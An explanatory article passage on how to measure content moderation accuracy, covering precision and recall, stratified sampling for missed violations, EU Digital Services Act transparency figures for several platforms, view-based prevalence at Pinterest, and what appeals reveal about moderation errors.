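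Wei and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall. They point to a related law, the EU's AI Act, which also uses the term. According to the expert guidelines that inspired that law, accuracy may not be the most suitable measure for every application. Wei and colleagues also argue from the rights at stake. Each wrongful removal interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and each piece of illegal hate speech that stays up is a failure to protect someone from discrimination. Low precision is a sign of the first problem and low recall a sign of the second. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, so it hides which one a platform is sacrificing.

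The pairing fits hate speech better than other content, since missing an advertisement for fake watches, for example, isn't discrimination. But the argument for reporting both figures doesn't depend on the pairing, because a platform can usually gain precision by demanding more certainty before it removes anything, and it then misses more. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09% in the first quarter of 2025, when Meta roughly halved its US mistakes by its own count. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

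To label illegal content, someone would have to turn legal definitions into instructions that annotators without legal training could follow. For content that breaks a platform's terms, Wei and colleagues suggest using the platform's own guidelines, because they already exist in a usable form. Using them is convenient and tests whether the software does what the platform intends, but the resulting figure leaves out errors in the rules themselves.

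### How to count what a platform missed

Precision is easy to estimate, because an auditor can label a random sample of removals. Recall also requires the number of violations the platform missed, which are scattered among all the posts it left up. If one visible post in 1,000 is a violation, an auditor who labels 1,000 at random will find about one on average, and could easily find none or three.

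Wei and colleagues reduce the work with stratified sampling:

1. A classifier scores every visible post, and the auditor sorts the posts into groups by score.
2. Annotators label a small pilot sample, such as 50 posts, from each group.
3. The auditor assigns further labelling to the groups where the pilot found a mixture of violations and harmless posts. A group in which nearly every post is harmless needs little more.
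4. The auditor averages the groups' results, weighting each group by its size.

Suppose a classifier gives 90% of posts low scores and 10% high scores, and that one in 1,000 of the low-scoring posts and one in 20 of the high-scoring posts are violations. The overall share is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. A poor classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people label every post used in the average. In simulations, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

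The team then tried it on Reddit comments from December 2022. They looked for personal attacks in six communities and labelled a pilot sample of about 400 visible comments from each.

| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Comments removed | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.00% | 0.77% | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 0.70% | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 0.75% | 15% |
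| r/pcmasterrace | 4.00% | 0.89% | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.00% | 2.06% | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.50% | 7.65% | 84% |

The last column is an upper limit because the team didn't have full records of the removed comments and counted every removal as a correctly removed attack. The limit is informative for r/politics, where moderators removed at most one attack in ten. It is nearly useless for r/legaladvice, where moderators also remove many comments for being off-topic. If a tenth of their removals were attacks, recall would be about 34%.

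The researchers also set the ground truth themselves, using a definition of personal attack from earlier research. Two of the six communities had no specific rule against personal attacks, only broader rules about respectful or constructive conversation, so some of the "missed" comments may have been permitted. The study's main purpose was to show that recall can be measured with little enough effort to be reported, and it does show this. It is weaker evidence about how well these moderators enforce their rules.

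### What the 2026 reports disclose

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has since settled which measures platforms must report. Its templates require platforms to give accuracy, precision and recall for each automated system and to describe how they calculated the figures. Very large platforms must also break the figures down by official EU language. The templates don't specify whose labels count as correct. They also ask for recall "for automatically removed content", which is odd if taken literally, because a system can't have missed anything it removed.

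The first reports in this format cover July to December 2025 and appeared in early 2026. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall figures, which make up the first three columns below. The last column is a calculation from them. Every error is either a miss or a false alarm, so if the three figures come from one test, they determine what share of the test items were violations:

share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

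For TikTok this is 0.082 ÷ 0.085, or about 96%.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| YouTube | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Roughly 75% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
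| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

YouTube's row bears out the warning about literal accuracy. Its system for ordinary videos and comments caught 15 violations in every 10,000, and its accuracy was 98.9%, the same as a program that flagged nothing. (For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996.)

The implied shares suggest that the platforms ran quite different tests. Facebook's figures fit a sample of ordinary content, where violations are rare. TikTok's fit a set consisting almost entirely of violations, such as posts that its systems or users had already flagged. Recall on a set like that leaves out violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's 0.938 is not comparable with Facebook's 0.52, which may come from a harder test. Snapchat's figures can't all come from one test, because a system with its precision and recall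 would have an accuracy of at least 0.88. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems. If other platforms did the same, their implied shares are unreliable.

A change of measure can also look like a change in performance. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, and its accuracy under the new template was 91.8%. The earlier figure may have been a kind of precision, however. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes the new figure of 97.6% as the share of automated decisions that TikTok later confirmed, and adds that the report counted comments for the first time. If the 99.2% measured the same thing, the rate fell by 1.6 percentage points on a wider range of content, rather than by 7.4.

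The labels behind these scores come from the platforms. According to X's *DSA Transparency Report*, reviewers trained by its policy teams check a sample item by item before X launches an algorithm. These reviewers are well placed to notice errors in applying the policy, unless their trainers have misread it too. The Act also requires an outside audit, but the audit report that X (2025) published lists "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks" among X's own responsibilities, so the auditor examines X against requirements that X has helped to interpret.

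Outsiders also can't relabel the decisions, because the public database gives details about each one, such as its date and legal ground, but no link to the post. Its totals don't always match the platforms' reports either. Facebook's two counts of actions taken on its own initiative under its terms differ by about 7%. For user content on YouTube, the report lists 29.95 million such actions and the database lists 0.17 million. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams inside some companies produce the two sets of figures.

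### Working out recall from prevalence

When a platform publishes its prevalence and precision, outsiders can sometimes calculate its recall. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts, of which 0.2% violate the policy, and the platform removes 1,500 posts, 90% of them correctly. It has then removed 1,350 of the 2,000 violating posts, a recall of 67.5%.

- Violating posts: 1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000
- Correct removals: 1,500 × 0.9 = 1,350
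- Recall: 1,350 ÷ 2,000 = 67.5%

This calculation works only if prevalence covers all posts, including those the platform later removed. If 0.2% is the share of violations among the 998,500 posts still visible, the platform missed another 1,997 violating posts, and recall is 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 1,997), or about 40%. Readers can't tell which recall figure is correct unless the platform specifies which posts the percentage covers.

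Every term depends on the policy version. In the first calculation the platform missed 650 violations. If 500 of them are jokes and a new version permits jokes, only 1,500 violations remain and recall rises to 90%. Precision stays at 90%, and measured prevalence falls to 0.15%. Two of the three published figures therefore improve, although the platform has made exactly the same decisions. This illustrates the self-certification objection, which a reader can answer only by asking for recall under both versions.

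Small labelling errors matter too, because harmless posts greatly outnumber violations. If the labeller who measures prevalence recognises 90% of violations and wrongly flags one harmless post in 1,000, they will correctly flag 1,800 of the 2,000 violations and wrongly flag 998 other posts. Measured prevalence is then 0.28% instead of 0.2%, and the platform's apparent recall falls by almost 20 points, to 48%.

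Statisticians can correct for this if they know the labeller's error rates:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.28% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.2%. But the error rates come from comparing the labeller with a golden set, so the correction can be no more accurate than the experts' reading of the policy.

### Counting views

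Platforms usually measure prevalence by views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which prevalence is views of violating content on a given day divided by all views that day. The policy in effect that day determines which content is violating.

Violations' share of posts can differ greatly from their share of views. Suppose 1,000 posts include two violations, and each harmless post gets 100 views. If the platform removes the two violations after five views each, they make up 0.2% of posts and 0.01% of views. If each gets 5,000 views before anyone notices, they make up 9% of views. Counting views sensibly measures how much violating content people see, and the figure is lower when a platform acts quickly. But a prevalence of views can't go into the recall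 calculation above, which needs a count of posts. The Commission's templates ask for a measure of exposure and give the share of views as an example, so readers of the European reports will often find a figure they can't use to calculate recall.

Pinterest draws a new sample of posts every day, favouring those that many people saw or that its safety models rate as risky. This method raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold in three policy areas. The calculation then corrects for the unequal chances of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be chosen as another with the same number of views counts a tenth as much. The safety models affect which posts the system examines, but not the labels those posts receive.

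The language model that labels the sample has to do well on Pinterest's golden set, and people also check a random selection of its labels. Pinterest records which versions of the policy, instructions and model it used for each day's results, and periodically relabels older samples to compare periods under the same policy.

With between 10,000 and 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence from one week to the next. More labels wouldn't always help, because Dobi and colleagues report that in many areas, shifts in what people post and doubtful labels in borderline cases move the daily figure more than sampling chance does. Where doubtful labels are the cause, they recommend better instructions and more human checks. Outsiders can assess the method but not the results, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence levels confidential.

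YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised its "Violative View Rate" (the share of views that go to violating videos), according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. Someone who saw only the rate might have concluded that enforcement had got worse.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU can take a dispute with a platform to a certified out-of-court body, whose reviewers the platform doesn't employ. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Their rulings aren't binding, but the European Commission's templates require platforms to report what share of the reversals they carried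 out.

Platforms can be wrong in half of disputed decisions and still be right in most decisions overall. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals in mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so by Meta's own labels about 9% and 8% of removals were mistakes. Meta has also said that its mistakes make up less than 0.1% of all content posted. All of these figures could be correct, because the first is a share of disputes, the second a share of removals and the third a share of all content.

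Users choose which decisions to dispute, and they don't choose at random. Consider two platforms that each remove 1,500 posts, and a dispute body that always decides correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 150 | 600 |
| Wrongful removals that users dispute | 30 | 30 |
| Correct removals that users dispute | 20 | 20 |
| Reversal rate | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongful share of all removals | 10% | 40% |

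Platform B makes four times as many mistakes, but its users are less likely to complain, perhaps because it hides the appeal form. To correct for this, an analyst would need to know how often users dispute wrongful removals and how often they dispute correct ones, which requires already knowing which removals were wrongful.

More selection happens after users complain. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that the Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. About 3,300 were within its remit, and it had decided around 1,500. It ruled on only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about YouTube because, it said, YouTube hadn't sent it the content. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards. The Oversight Board is more selective still. It picks a small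 number of cases that raise difficult or important questions, so a high reversal rate would be a poor guide to Meta's ordinary decisions even if every ruling were right.

A reinstatement rate is more useful when it is measured against all of a platform's removals. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and restored 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8% of removals. This figure leaves out wrongful removals that nobody challenged, and it may include removals that were correct at the time. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, for example, counts posts as restored when circumstances change as well as when the company made a mistake.

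Appeals also reveal little about violations that a platform missed, because people can challenge a rejected report only if someone reported the post. Nor does a reversal rate distinguish errors in applying a policy from errors in the policy itself. A dispute body might overturn a removal because the moderator misread the policy or because it thinks the policy is too strict. A ruling that upholds a removal may also leave a bad rule in place.

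Measuring an overall error rate requires a random sample of all decisions, including decisions to leave posts up. People outside the company must label the sample using the internal guidance and the version of the policy in force when each decision was made. Wei and colleagues' sampling method would keep the cost down. Appeals are better at uncovering unusual problems. If 40 charities complain that a platform removed posts in which they quoted insults to condemn them, the dispute body has found a fault that a random sample of 1,000 decisions might easily have missed.
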